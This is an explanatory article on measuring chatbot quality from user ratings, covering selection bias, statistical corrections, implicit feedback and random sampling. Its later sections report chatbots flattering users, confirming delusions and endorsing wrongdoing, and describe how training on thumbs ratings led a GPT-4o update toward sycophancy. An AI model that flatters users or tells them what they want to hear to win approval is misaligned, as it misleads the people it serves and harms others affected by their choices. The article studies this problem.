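Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment, though both associations were weak. Among the 78 respondents who had never given feedback, the most common reason, given by 35%, was that they did not know they could, so a missing rating does not always reflect how satisfied the user was.

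The survey can't show how large these groups are among all users. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly on forums for AI enthusiasts and partly through a paid panel that they screened with a question about feedback. More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 84% had given ChatGPT feedback. Of those who had used the thumbs, 53% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. This is hard to reconcile with the response rates that companies record, which suggests that people overestimate how often they rate. A surplus of young, frequent users among those who rate would still matter, because Petrova and colleagues found that younger and older people rank chatbots differently. Anthropic cautions that its thumbs data are unrepresentative.

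Records of actual behaviour are better evidence than memory. Chen and colleagues used logs of more than 36,000 OpenHands sessions by 15,000 developers to compare rated with unrated sessions on 15 features, including the kind of task, the mood of the user's messages, signs that the agent had failed and whether it had pushed code to the project's shared repository. Users rated 1,747 sessions, giving an average of 4.07 stars. The only feature that differed more than slightly was the number of messages from the user. Rated sessions had more, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.32, which means a random rated session had more messages than a random unrated one about 66% of the time. For the other 14 features, the correlation was around 0.1 or less.

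Chen and colleagues conclude that more engaged or talkative users leave ratings, and that those who don't probably run into similar problems. The product's design may explain part of the difference in message counts between rated and unrated sessions, since longer OpenHands sessions include more requests for a rating. If users answered 1% of these requests, a session with two requests would get a rating about 2% of the time, and a session with ten almost 10% of the time.

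This is the most reassuring evidence so far that rated conversations can resemble unrated ones, but the 15 features predict ratings poorly. The best model that Chen and colleagues built from them had a correlation of 0.29 with the stars users gave, so it explained less than a tenth of the variation. Two sessions can match on every feature even though one developer is delighted and the other is fed up, and the comparison cannot show which of them is more likely to leave a rating. Chen and colleagues also use the rated sessions to estimate satisfaction in the unrated ones, which is valid only if both come from the same distribution. The comparison makes that assumption more plausible but does not prove it.

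### Why the bias can go either way

Ratings are too low when dissatisfied users are more likely to respond, and too high when satisfied users are. If the two response rates in the example were swapped, the same chatbot would receive 8,000 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, or 97.6% positive. At those rates, even a chatbot with 40% good conversations would get 87% positive ratings.

Whether satisfied or dissatisfied users respond more depends largely on how and when the company asks. A thumbs-down button beside each answer lets annoyed users complain, while contented users have less reason to respond because they already have what they came for. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), two engineers at Cisco, assume that chatbot users respond far more often when something breaks than when it delights them. A request at the end of the conversation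 gets more responses from satisfied users if the unhappy ones have already left, like the people who interrupted Alexa and never heard its question.

Users can express only approval with Meta AI's heart reaction. Han and colleagues found that hearts are concentrated in conversations where people bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing, and that users often give one as a friendly way to end the chat. Users rarely give a heart for a refusal, even when the model was right to refuse. If more people asked for birthday poems one week, the number of hearts would therefore rise without any change in the model.

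Ratings of a single product can overrepresent some frustrated users and underrepresent others. When Chen and colleagues read 20 low-rated OpenHands sessions, they saw developers sending message after message as the agent repeated its errors. Each new attempt brought another rating request, which would make these developers more likely to appear in the data. Other developers seem to give up early. Rated sessions with GPT-5 contained 32% fewer user messages than those with Claude Sonnet 4, and Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that people abandoned the work. Those who left after one bad attempt had only one chance to rate it. The average of 4.07 stars could therefore be too low or too high, and comparing it with another product's average would mean little because the other product may ask for ratings at a different moment.

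### Weighting the ratings that exist

The oldest corrections come from opinion polling, where some groups also answer more often than others. Inverse-probability weighting multiplies each rating by one divided by the chance that its author would respond. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, each thumbs-up stands for 100 conversations and each thumbs-down for ten. The 800 thumbs up then represent 80,000 conversations and the 2,000 thumbs down 20,000, which recovers the true quality of 80%.

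The arithmetic works because the example gives the two response rates, which a real company does not know. It can calculate the response rate for each topic, type of device or length of conversation. In post-stratification, the company sorts all conversations into such groups, finds the positivity rate in each, and averages these rates, weighting each by its group's share of all conversations, rated or not. Inverse-probability weighting gives the same result when its response rates come from the same groups.

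Suppose that the chatbot's 100,000 conversations consist of 80,000 about writing, of which 90% are good, and 20,000 about code, of which 40% are good. Overall quality is still 80%. First let 1% of the writers and 10% of the programmers rate, whether satisfied or not. There are again 2,800 ratings, but programmers left 2,000 of them, and the plain positivity rate is 54.3%. Post-stratification corrects this completely:

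$$0.8\times 90\% + 0.2\times 40\% = 80\%$$

If response rates instead depend on satisfaction, with 1% of satisfied and 10% of dissatisfied users rating in both groups, the positivity rate is 47.4% for writing and 6.3% for code, and the weighted average is 39.1%. That is better than the unweighted 28.6%, because the unhappy programmers no longer count too heavily, but it is still 41 points too low.

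Post-stratification assumes that ratings are missing at random within each group, meaning that whether a user rates is unrelated to whether the conversation was good. Narrower groups make this assumption more believable but leave fewer ratings in each, and it can fail even within the narrowest topic. Morandi and Viswanathan give the example of conversations about resetting a password, in which frustrated users may well be more likely to leave a rating than satisfied ones.

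### Adding knowledge about response rates

Morandi and Viswanathan address both the scarcity of ratings within topics and the link between users' satisfaction and whether they leave a rating. Their software turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar prompts into topics, and fits a hierarchical Bayesian model. A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a range of values considered plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to narrow that range. In a hierarchical model, the topics share a prior, which the model estimates from all of them together.

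The shared prior keeps a few ratings from producing extreme estimates. Suppose the average positivity across topics is 28.6% and the model gives this average the same weight as ten ratings. A topic with three thumbs down and no thumbs up then gets an estimate of 2.86 out of 13, or 22%, instead of zero. With 300 thumbs down and no thumbs up, the estimate would be below 1%, because the topic's own data outweigh the prior. The prior reduces noise but does not correct the selection effect, because the average is itself biased.

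The model has three unknowns for each topic: the true quality, the response rate of satisfied users, and the response rate of dissatisfied users. The number of ratings and the share that are positive are not enough to determine all three, which is why the counts in the earlier example fitted any quality from 0.8% to 98%. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add prior assumptions about how people respond: satisfied users probably respond around 7% of the time (most likely between 4% and 11%), and dissatisfied users are probably about 2.5 times as likely to respond (most likely between 1.4 and 4.6 times). They put no such information into the prior for quality, because that would assume the answer the model is meant to estimate.

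To test the model they needed to know the truth, so they simulated the selection. They took 20,000 chatbot answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had scored every answer from one to ten, and they counted a score of seven or more as good. By that standard, 62.5% of the answers were good. For each topic the simulator drew a response rate for satisfied users between 2% and 12%, and a factor by which dissatisfied users were more likely to respond. Simulated users who responded always gave the correct thumb. Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the exercise with different upper limits on the factor. The table gives the error of each estimate in percentage points:

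| Upper limit on the factor | Plain average | Weighting by topic | Model with weak priors | Model with informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect of satisfaction) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

The last two columns come from models with the same structure but different priors. Without information about response rates, the elaborate model did worse than simple weighting in every row. At the limit of 10, the setting that Morandi and Viswanathan examine most closely, four models with weak priors were off by 22 to 33 points. One of them, which assumed the same response rates for every topic, gave an estimate of 85%, which was too high. The model that had information about response rates was off by 4 to 13 points across all rows.

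The abstract gives the plain average's errors as 25 to 43 points, but the detailed results start at 2.5 points, in the first row, where satisfaction had no effect on response. There the informed model did much worse than the plain average, because it was built on the assumption that dissatisfied users respond more and so corrected for a bias that didn't exist. A company whose satisfied users are more likely to leave ratings could make its estimate worse in the same way.

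The simulation also gave the model unusually good information, because the prior was centred on 7%, the exact average of response rates drawn evenly between 2% and 12%. Even so, in 50 repetitions at the limit of 10, the model's 95% intervals were typically 40 points wide. They contained the true quality every time, but the central estimate was too low in 45 of the 50. With intervals that wide, a company can detect that its positivity rate is badly off, but it cannot confirm that last month's update improved the chatbot by five points.

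Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can take its priors from its own dashboard by assuming, for this purpose only, that about half of the conversations are good. The satisfied users' response rate is then twice the number of thumbs up per conversation, and the ratio of the dissatisfied users' response rate to the satisfied users' equals the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up. With 800 thumbs up and 2,000 thumbs down, the satisfied users' response rate is 1.6% and the ratio is 2.5. But multiplying the observed odds of 0.4 by 2.5 gives odds of 1, or a quality of 50%. Any other pair of counts would give the same result, because the shortcut assumes 50% at the start.

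They argue that this is not circular because the priors are wide and the true quality of a commercial chatbot will lie between 30% and 70%. Wide priors do help when the assumption is slightly wrong, but they help less in the running example, where the true ratio is ten, far above the centre of 2.5. Their own leading case, a deployed system with a positivity rate of 34% and a true quality of 83%, falls outside the 30% to 70% range. By the selection formula, its dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

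That case is weak evidence in any event. Its figures come from an earlier publication that Morandi co-wrote, *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025). It is a defensive publication, which a company releases to prevent others from patenting an idea. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that it contains no public, reproducible test of the method, and they leave confirmation on a real product of known quality to future work. So far, the evidence for the method comes from simulated users and from answer quality as judged by GPT-4.

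Two further results cast doubt on relying on such a model unsupervised. The grouping software could not assign 49% of the answers to any topic, and Morandi and Viswanathan dropped them. In a real service, these would include many answers to unusual requests, for which ratings are scarcest. A basic model that left out the link between users' satisfaction and whether they leave a rating predicted the observed ratings almost as well as the informed model, but its estimate of quality was off by 26 points, compared with 8 for the informed model. A good fit to the ratings therefore doesn't show that the correction has worked.

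### When the user copies the answer, or doesn't

Implicit feedback, such as copying an answer, produces far more data than ratings do, but the absence of a copy is even harder to interpret than a missing rating. Users can record displeasure with a thumbs-down, but copying has no equivalent negative signal.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to infer from such actions which answers users like. They assume that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are in a situation where people copy things. Someone who asks a factual question may paste a good answer into a document, while someone who is just chatting will rarely copy anything, however much they enjoy the answer. If either condition fails, or both do, the log looks the same, so it doesn't show whether a user who copied nothing disliked the answer or just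 had no reason to copy it.

The method, ImplicitRM, trains two predictors side by side, one for whether the user likes an answer and one for whether the situation invites copying. For each uncopied answer it uses the current predictions to estimate how likely each of the three hidden explanations is, and then retrains both predictors on those estimates. Suppose the predictors give an answer a 60% chance of being liked and the situation a 20% chance of leading to a copy. The chance that the user liked an answer they didn't copy is then

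$$\frac{0.6\times(1-0.2)}{1-0.6\times 0.2} = 55\%$$

A naive method would count this answer as a failure. Han and colleagues in effect did this when they trained a model to predict hearts and labelled every message without one as a zero. They noticed that the model sometimes scored justified refusals low. Filtering the data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety score to offset the bias.

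Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets in which the true preferences are known. They simulated users copying responses in a way that hid most of those preferences from the model. They scored its predictions by $R^2$, the share of the variation in true preferences that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
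| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the gain comes from not treating silence as dislike, a mistake several rival methods also avoid. Letting the tendency to copy vary between situations also helps. When Wang and colleagues held it fixed, $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65. The advantage over the naive method was largest when few satisfied users acted, which is what one would expect on a real service.

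The method still has the problem of too many unknowns. If the two predictions in the example were swapped, with a 20% chance that the user likes the answer and a 60% chance that the situation leads to a copy, the expected rate of copying would still be 12%. But the chance that an uncopied answer pleased its user would drop from 55% to 9%. Copying data alone cannot distinguish these cases, so ImplicitRM has to rely on patterns across many prompts and answers. Wang and colleagues prove that it is unbiased only if its estimates of the hidden groups are correct. The method also treats every copy as a sign of approval, although people copy by mistake, and a programmer may copy faulty code to see whether it runs.

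### Asking a random sample

The missing information must come from a source other than voluntary ratings. Marlin and colleagues obtained it by choosing songs at random and having LaunchCast users rate them. A chatbot company can similarly pick conversations at random, ask those users for a rating, and make it easy to answer.

Choosing at random does not oblige anyone to reply, so the response rate still matters. If a share *a* of the sample answers and a share *p* of those answers are positive, the true quality of the sample must lie between

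$$ap \quad\text{and}\quad ap + (1-a)$$

The lower limit is the satisfaction rate if everyone who did not answer was dissatisfied, and the upper limit is the rate if they were all satisfied. The width of the range is therefore the share who did not answer. The voluntary ratings in the example had a response rate of 2.8%, which gives a range from 0.8% to 98%.

Suppose instead that the company asks 2,000 randomly chosen users, of whom 1,600 are satisfied, and that 60% of the satisfied users and 70% of the dissatisfied ones reply. It receives 960 thumbs up and 280 thumbs down. The true quality must now lie between 48% and 86%. The positivity rate is 77.4%, within three points of the true 80%, because the two response rates are similar. These 1,240 replies are far more informative than the 2,800 voluntary ratings.

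The sample also makes the voluntary ratings more useful. A quality of 77.4% means about 3.4 satisfied users for every dissatisfied one, compared with 0.4 among the volunteers, so the company can infer that dissatisfied users are about 8.6 times as likely to rate unprompted. It can use that ratio to correct ordinary ratings in the following weeks, or as the prior in a model like Morandi and Viswanathan's. They expect such a ratio to hold for new versions of a chatbot as long as the feedback buttons stay the same. That seems optimistic, since a friendlier model could make satisfied users more willing to use the same buttons, and the company would have to repeat the sample to detect the change. For the same reason, an A/B test needs a separate sample for each version.

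Prompting users for a rating interrupts them, which some resent, and misses anyone who leaves before the prompt appears. It would be easier to ask users how often they rate when they are pleased or annoyed, but the ChatGPT survey suggests that people overstate how often they rate.

As another check, Morandi and Viswanathan propose having people read a small set of conversations and judge their quality. These reviewers can judge conversations that users didn't rate, and if the company picks the set at random, users' willingness to respond doesn't affect which conversations are included. But where satisfaction and quality differ, as they did over the translator's tax return, the gap between the reviewers' judgments and the positivity rate will reflect both who responded and what pleased them.

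## Do users reward answers that are bad for them?

Even if every user left a rating, a chatbot could get higher ratings by giving worse answers. Some users don't recognize errors, like the translator who gave bad tax advice a thumbs-up, and some praise a chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused. The best-studied cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate or works against their interests.

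Suppose every user gives each of two chatbots a thumbs up or thumbs down, and 20% of users are mistaken about what they ask. The honest chatbot corrects these users, while the sycophantic one agrees with them. Users who are right get the same answer from both.

| | Honest chatbot | Sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers | 100% | 80% |
| Thumbs up from users who are right | 90% | 90% |
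| Thumbs up from users who are mistaken | 50% | 90% |
| Positivity rate | 82% | 90% |

The sycophantic chatbot's lead in positivity is

$$m(a-c) = 0.2\times(0.9-0.5) = 8 \text{ points}$$

where *m* is the share of users who are mistaken, *a* is the share of them who approve when the chatbot agrees, and *c* is the share who approve when it corrects them. More ratings would only make the company surer of the wrong winner. Weighting would not help either, because no ratings are missing.

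These numbers are invented, but in 2025 OpenAI released a model after a similar mistake.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI wrote a week later that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had trained the update partly by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

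OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The changes included using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as work on fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT use what it has stored about a person. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so generally.

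A simplified calculation shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer three points higher. Each new signal gets 15% of the total weight and the main signal gets the rest. The flattering answer's lead is then

$$\text{one new signal: } 0.15\times 3-0.85\times 1=-0.40$$

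$$\text{both new signals: } 0.30\times 3-0.70\times 1=+0.20$$

The honest answer still scores higher when either signal is added alone, but the flattering answer scores higher when both are added, even though together they make up less than a third of the weight. OpenAI's account does not include the weights, and some of the changes OpenAI made were not reward signals, so the real interaction may have been quite different.

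OpenAI still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The ratings could still do the damage they did because a signal that correctly identifies most bad answers can also slightly favor flattery, and training will increase whatever the signal favors.

### Why the tests missed it

Before a launch, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared material without live users. The new model's results generally looked good. The A/B tests also seemed to show that the small number of people who tried the model liked it. But those tests relied on users' feedback and usage, so they measured much the same thing that the new training signal rewarded. Because the model had been trained partly to win approval, users' approval was weak evidence that its answers were better.

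Some of OpenAI's expert testers, employees who talk to each new model before its release, warned that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing, where some testers worried more about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discourages it.

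OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against vague unease. It launched the update because of the positive user signals, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching early usage and internal signals, the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback was among the signals it watched that weekend, so feedback may have helped expose the problem as well as cause it. It is unclear from the account which signal led the company to its conclusion.

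### New launch rules and later tests

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. Testers' impressions can now be enough to stop a release even when the A/B test looks good. This rule addresses the bad decision in April more directly than any new metric could, but it works only if managers are willing to delay a popular model on impressions alone.

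OpenAI also planned an extra trial phase for users who volunteer. Volunteers may notice things that employees miss, but they are self-selected, and nothing suggests that they would be less susceptible to flattery than the people in the A/B test. OpenAI concedes that its evaluations will not catch everything. A sycophancy test detects only sycophancy, and users may go on to reward another trait that nobody has thought to test for.

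Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model when the company withdrew it in February 2026. The rollback had apparently reduced its sycophancy without eliminating it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes a newer check that does not depend on user preferences. Before releasing that model, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic to its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and removed identifying details. The new model rewrote the last answer in each conversation, and software labelled the results for behaviours relevant to safety. OpenAI could use the same procedure to count flattering answers to ordinary requests. However, the earlier turns come from the old model, so the check would miss cases where the new model gradually misleads users over many turns.

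### What Claude's users approved of

OpenAI's account gives no figures for how often users approve of answers that harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The paper defines people as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, or their judgments and actions conflict with their own values.

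A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly graded the potential for such harm. They used four levels, from none to severe:

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | Claude confirms delusions or invents information |
| Value judgments | The user regularly lets Claude decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgment to Claude |
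| Actions | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across areas of life |

The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest. In checks against human labels, the first step kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem, and more than 95% of Opus's grades were within one level of the human grade.

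The second figure is a lenient measure because it allows errors of one level. A model that graded every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe ones. The figure therefore can't show how accurately the model separates mild from moderate, the boundary that matters most here because Sharma and colleagues flagged conversations graded moderate or higher.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than when they worked on software (under 1%). In the conversations flagged for distorted beliefs, Claude most often endorsed what the user already believed and rarely made things up. For instance, it agreed that everyday coincidences proved a surveillance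 campaign. The user then built on the endorsement and asked for more.

The researchers applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of potential harm, flagged conversations had a higher positivity rate than rated conversations overall. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it isn't just the result of people who discuss relationships giving more generous ratings than programmers.

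Positivity was also above average in conversations with signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs. It was much lower in conversations with signs that users had acted or made value judgments against their own values. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

People may rate harmful answers well until they notice the harm, but the way the researchers identified harm would produce part of this pattern anyway. They counted complaints as signs of regret, and someone who complains in the chat is unlikely to press thumbs-up. Their signs of a false belief included thanks and remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which satisfied users also write. The finding about value judgments probably also rests on few conversations, since the same method detected no such case among the 1.5 million.

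### How much the thumbs can prove

Users rated flagged conversations more positively, but not necessarily because they liked the harmful part. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have approved of a well-written letter and ignored the bad advice that came with it. It is also unknown how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Many flagged conversations also ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and people who dislike a chatbot's answers have usually left by then.

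The selection effect alone could produce the whole difference. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied in both flagged and ordinary conversations. If satisfied users in ordinary conversations are half as likely to leave a rating as dissatisfied ones, 66.7% of the ratings there will be positive. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate flagged conversations, perhaps because those users feel attached to Claude, 80% of those ratings will be positive. Sharma and colleagues accept that problematic conversations may be more common among rated conversations than in ordinary traffic.

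The share of rated conversations with a flag rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. One possible reason is that better models prompted fewer complaints about basic failures, so troubling conversations made up a larger share of those that users rated. The researchers can't tell whether this explains the rise or whether troubling conversations became more common.

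Flagged conversations did not have lower thumbs ratings, which is evidence against the idea that users generally notice such behaviour and dislike it.

Companies rarely train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and is used to guide training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 prompts and kept the 360 that most reliably provoked disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt up to 32 times, and the preference model selected the answer it ranked highest from *N* of them. If a share *p* of the answers is disempowering, a preference model that always ranks such answers highest would select one with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, and a model that always ranks them lowest would do so with probability $p^N$. With *p* at 30% and *N* at 8, these probabilities are 94% and less than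 0.01%.

Selecting the answers rated highest by the actual preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, left the share of disempowering answers roughly unchanged. So the model did not favour disempowering answers, as the users who left thumbs ratings apparently did, but it offered little protection against them either. The prompts were artificial and the automatic grader was inconsistent, which could hide a modest effect in either direction.

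### Experiments in which everyone rates

Controlled experiments avoid the two main weaknesses of the thumbs data. Researchers randomly assign each person an answer and ask everyone to judge the one they get.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what users have done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases on average. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions about 87% of the time, compared with 39% for human advisers.

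Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In the first two, participants imagined that they were the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale:

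| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher, even though those replies made them less willing to apologise or make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

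A company would detect this preference easily. The margin of error in the live chats implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. By the earlier sample-size formula, an A/B test would need only about 150 ratings per version for an 80% chance of finding that users rate the sycophantic chatbot significantly higher.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral version. When Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, people often took them as mild endorsement. The ratings therefore show that people prefer approval to criticism. A tactful answer that raised the other side's view might have been rated higher than the critical one. The harm is clearer in the imagined disputes, where outsiders had agreed that the person was at fault, than in the live chats, where nobody established who was right. Some participants in those chats may have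 had good reason not to apologise, in which case the sycophantic chatbot gave them the better advice.

Hall and Hart published an experiment on chatbots in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. This account follows Lee (2026), *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, an article in Korean.

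People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt that they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The popular model had much the same effect as the validating one on both enjoyment and depth of thought. The experiment gives better evidence of what people enjoy than of what benefits them, because people can feel that they have learned more when they haven't, and they may write more only because they have to defend themselves.

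Some effects appear too late for a rating at the end of a chat to capture. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. Most people who chose a sycophantic chatbot did so because they felt understood, not because of its advice. Over the three weeks, their satisfaction with real-life interactions fell.

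### Is it paternalistic to overrule users?

It may seem arrogant for a company or researchers to decide that people shouldn't like an agreeable chatbot. TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* describes users who recognise the flattery and enjoy it anyway. An interviewee in the article who works on technology and mental health says that validation can help people accept their experiences and acknowledge their pain, but that it is dangerous when it encourages harmful or risky behaviour. Silberling reports that OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 but kept it available for another six months after many users objected, although several lawsuits linked the model to self-harm and delusions.

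*Who's in Charge?* contains some of the best arguments for this objection. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their own values, and that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its judgment for theirs, even with good intentions. They don't consider deference harmful in itself, and they accept that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. By their definition, a person who sends a difficult message written by Claude is not disempowered if they understand the situation correctly and the message fits their own values.

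This is a serious objection to several of the findings. Hall and Hart's participants may have wanted comfort, in which case the validating chatbot gave them what they wanted. In the live chats that Cheng and colleagues ran, a participant's reluctance to apologise may have been justified. Even in the imagined disputes, the standard of right and wrong came from a Reddit community, whose norms other people may not share.

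This objection is much weaker when users hold false beliefs. Someone who asks whether a series of coincidences proves that they are under surveillance wants to know the truth, so an answer that confirms a delusion fails them even if they give it a thumbs-up. The objection also does not apply to the people who regretted the messages Claude had drafted for them, since they had rejected their own earlier choice. The other people in a quarrel never chose to use the chatbot, and they share the harm when it persuades someone not to apologise.

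Many users also don't realize they are choosing flattery. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports experiments in which participants tended to regard sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Participants' own attitudes became more extreme and more certain after they talked to the sycophantic ones. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Unlike TechRadar's users, people who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion can't give informed consent to it.

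The experiments that PsyPost describes also suggest that a company can sometimes both please and inform users. Presenting facts one-sidedly accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. A chatbot could therefore acknowledge a user's feelings and still present the evidence on both sides. It might lose some approval when the evidence is unwelcome, but probably less than the openly critical chatbots did.

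A company can resolve much of the dispute by separating what it lets users choose from what it infers from their ratings. It can offer an agreeable chatbot to anyone who wants one without treating their thumbs up as proof that the advice was sound. Training on those ratings is harder to defend as respect for users' choices, because it changes the answers for everyone, including people who would rather be told when they are wrong. A company could also let users judge the advice later, by asking them again after a few weeks whether it had served them well.

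## What can be measured automatically in a conversation log, and how is a metric checked?

Software can easily score every stored conversation, but it is harder to show that the scores measure something worth knowing. The obvious test is to compare them with users' ratings, which the company has reason to distrust.

### Four kinds of metric

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's chatbot to move her flight from Thursday to Friday. The chatbot replies that changes may carry a fee and asks whether to go ahead. She writes, "I said Friday, please just change it." The chatbot repeats its sentence about the fee word for word, then tells her she is now on the Friday flight. She thanks it and leaves, but the airline's booking system still has her on the Thursday flight.

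Software can score this conversation in four ways:

| Kind of metric | What it uses | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and text statistics | Length, repetition, spread of topics | One sentence appears twice |
| Implicit feedback | What the user does or writes next | The repeated request suggests trouble, the thanks suggest success |
| LLM judge | Written criteria, such as "Does the chatbot state the fee before making a change?" | Fail: the chatbot never gave the amount |
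| Check against a record | Data from another system, such as the booking database | Fail: the booking has not changed |

Counts are the easiest to compute and give the same result every time, but their meaning depends on the situation. Repetition is a fault in this conversation but useful in a language lesson. Implicit feedback comes from the person who knows what she wanted, but this passenger ended with thanks because she wrongly believed the chatbot had changed her booking. An LLM judge can apply almost any written criterion, but it can't detect this serious failure from the transcript alone, because the failure appears only in the database. A chat about a novel or a bereavement has no database to check.

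### The 2017 Alexa Prize

During the first Alexa Prize, Amazon compared several such metrics with users' ratings, in what Venkatesh and colleagues believed was the largest evaluation of chatbots yet. When a customer asked Alexa to chat, Amazon connected them to a randomly chosen competing bot without naming it, so every bot had a similar audience. Afterwards, Alexa asked the customer to rate, out of five stars, how they felt about speaking with the bot again.

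The competition produced hundreds of thousands of ratings and millions of conversations, which lasted 12 turns on average. The average rating was about three stars, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Venkatesh and colleagues wanted a more detailed picture of each bot's strengths and weaknesses than star ratings could provide.

To measure coherence, annotators read hundreds of thousands of randomly selected exchanges and marked the responses that were incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. The response error rate is then

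$$\text{RER} = \frac{\text{number of incoherent responses}}{\text{total number of utterances}}$$

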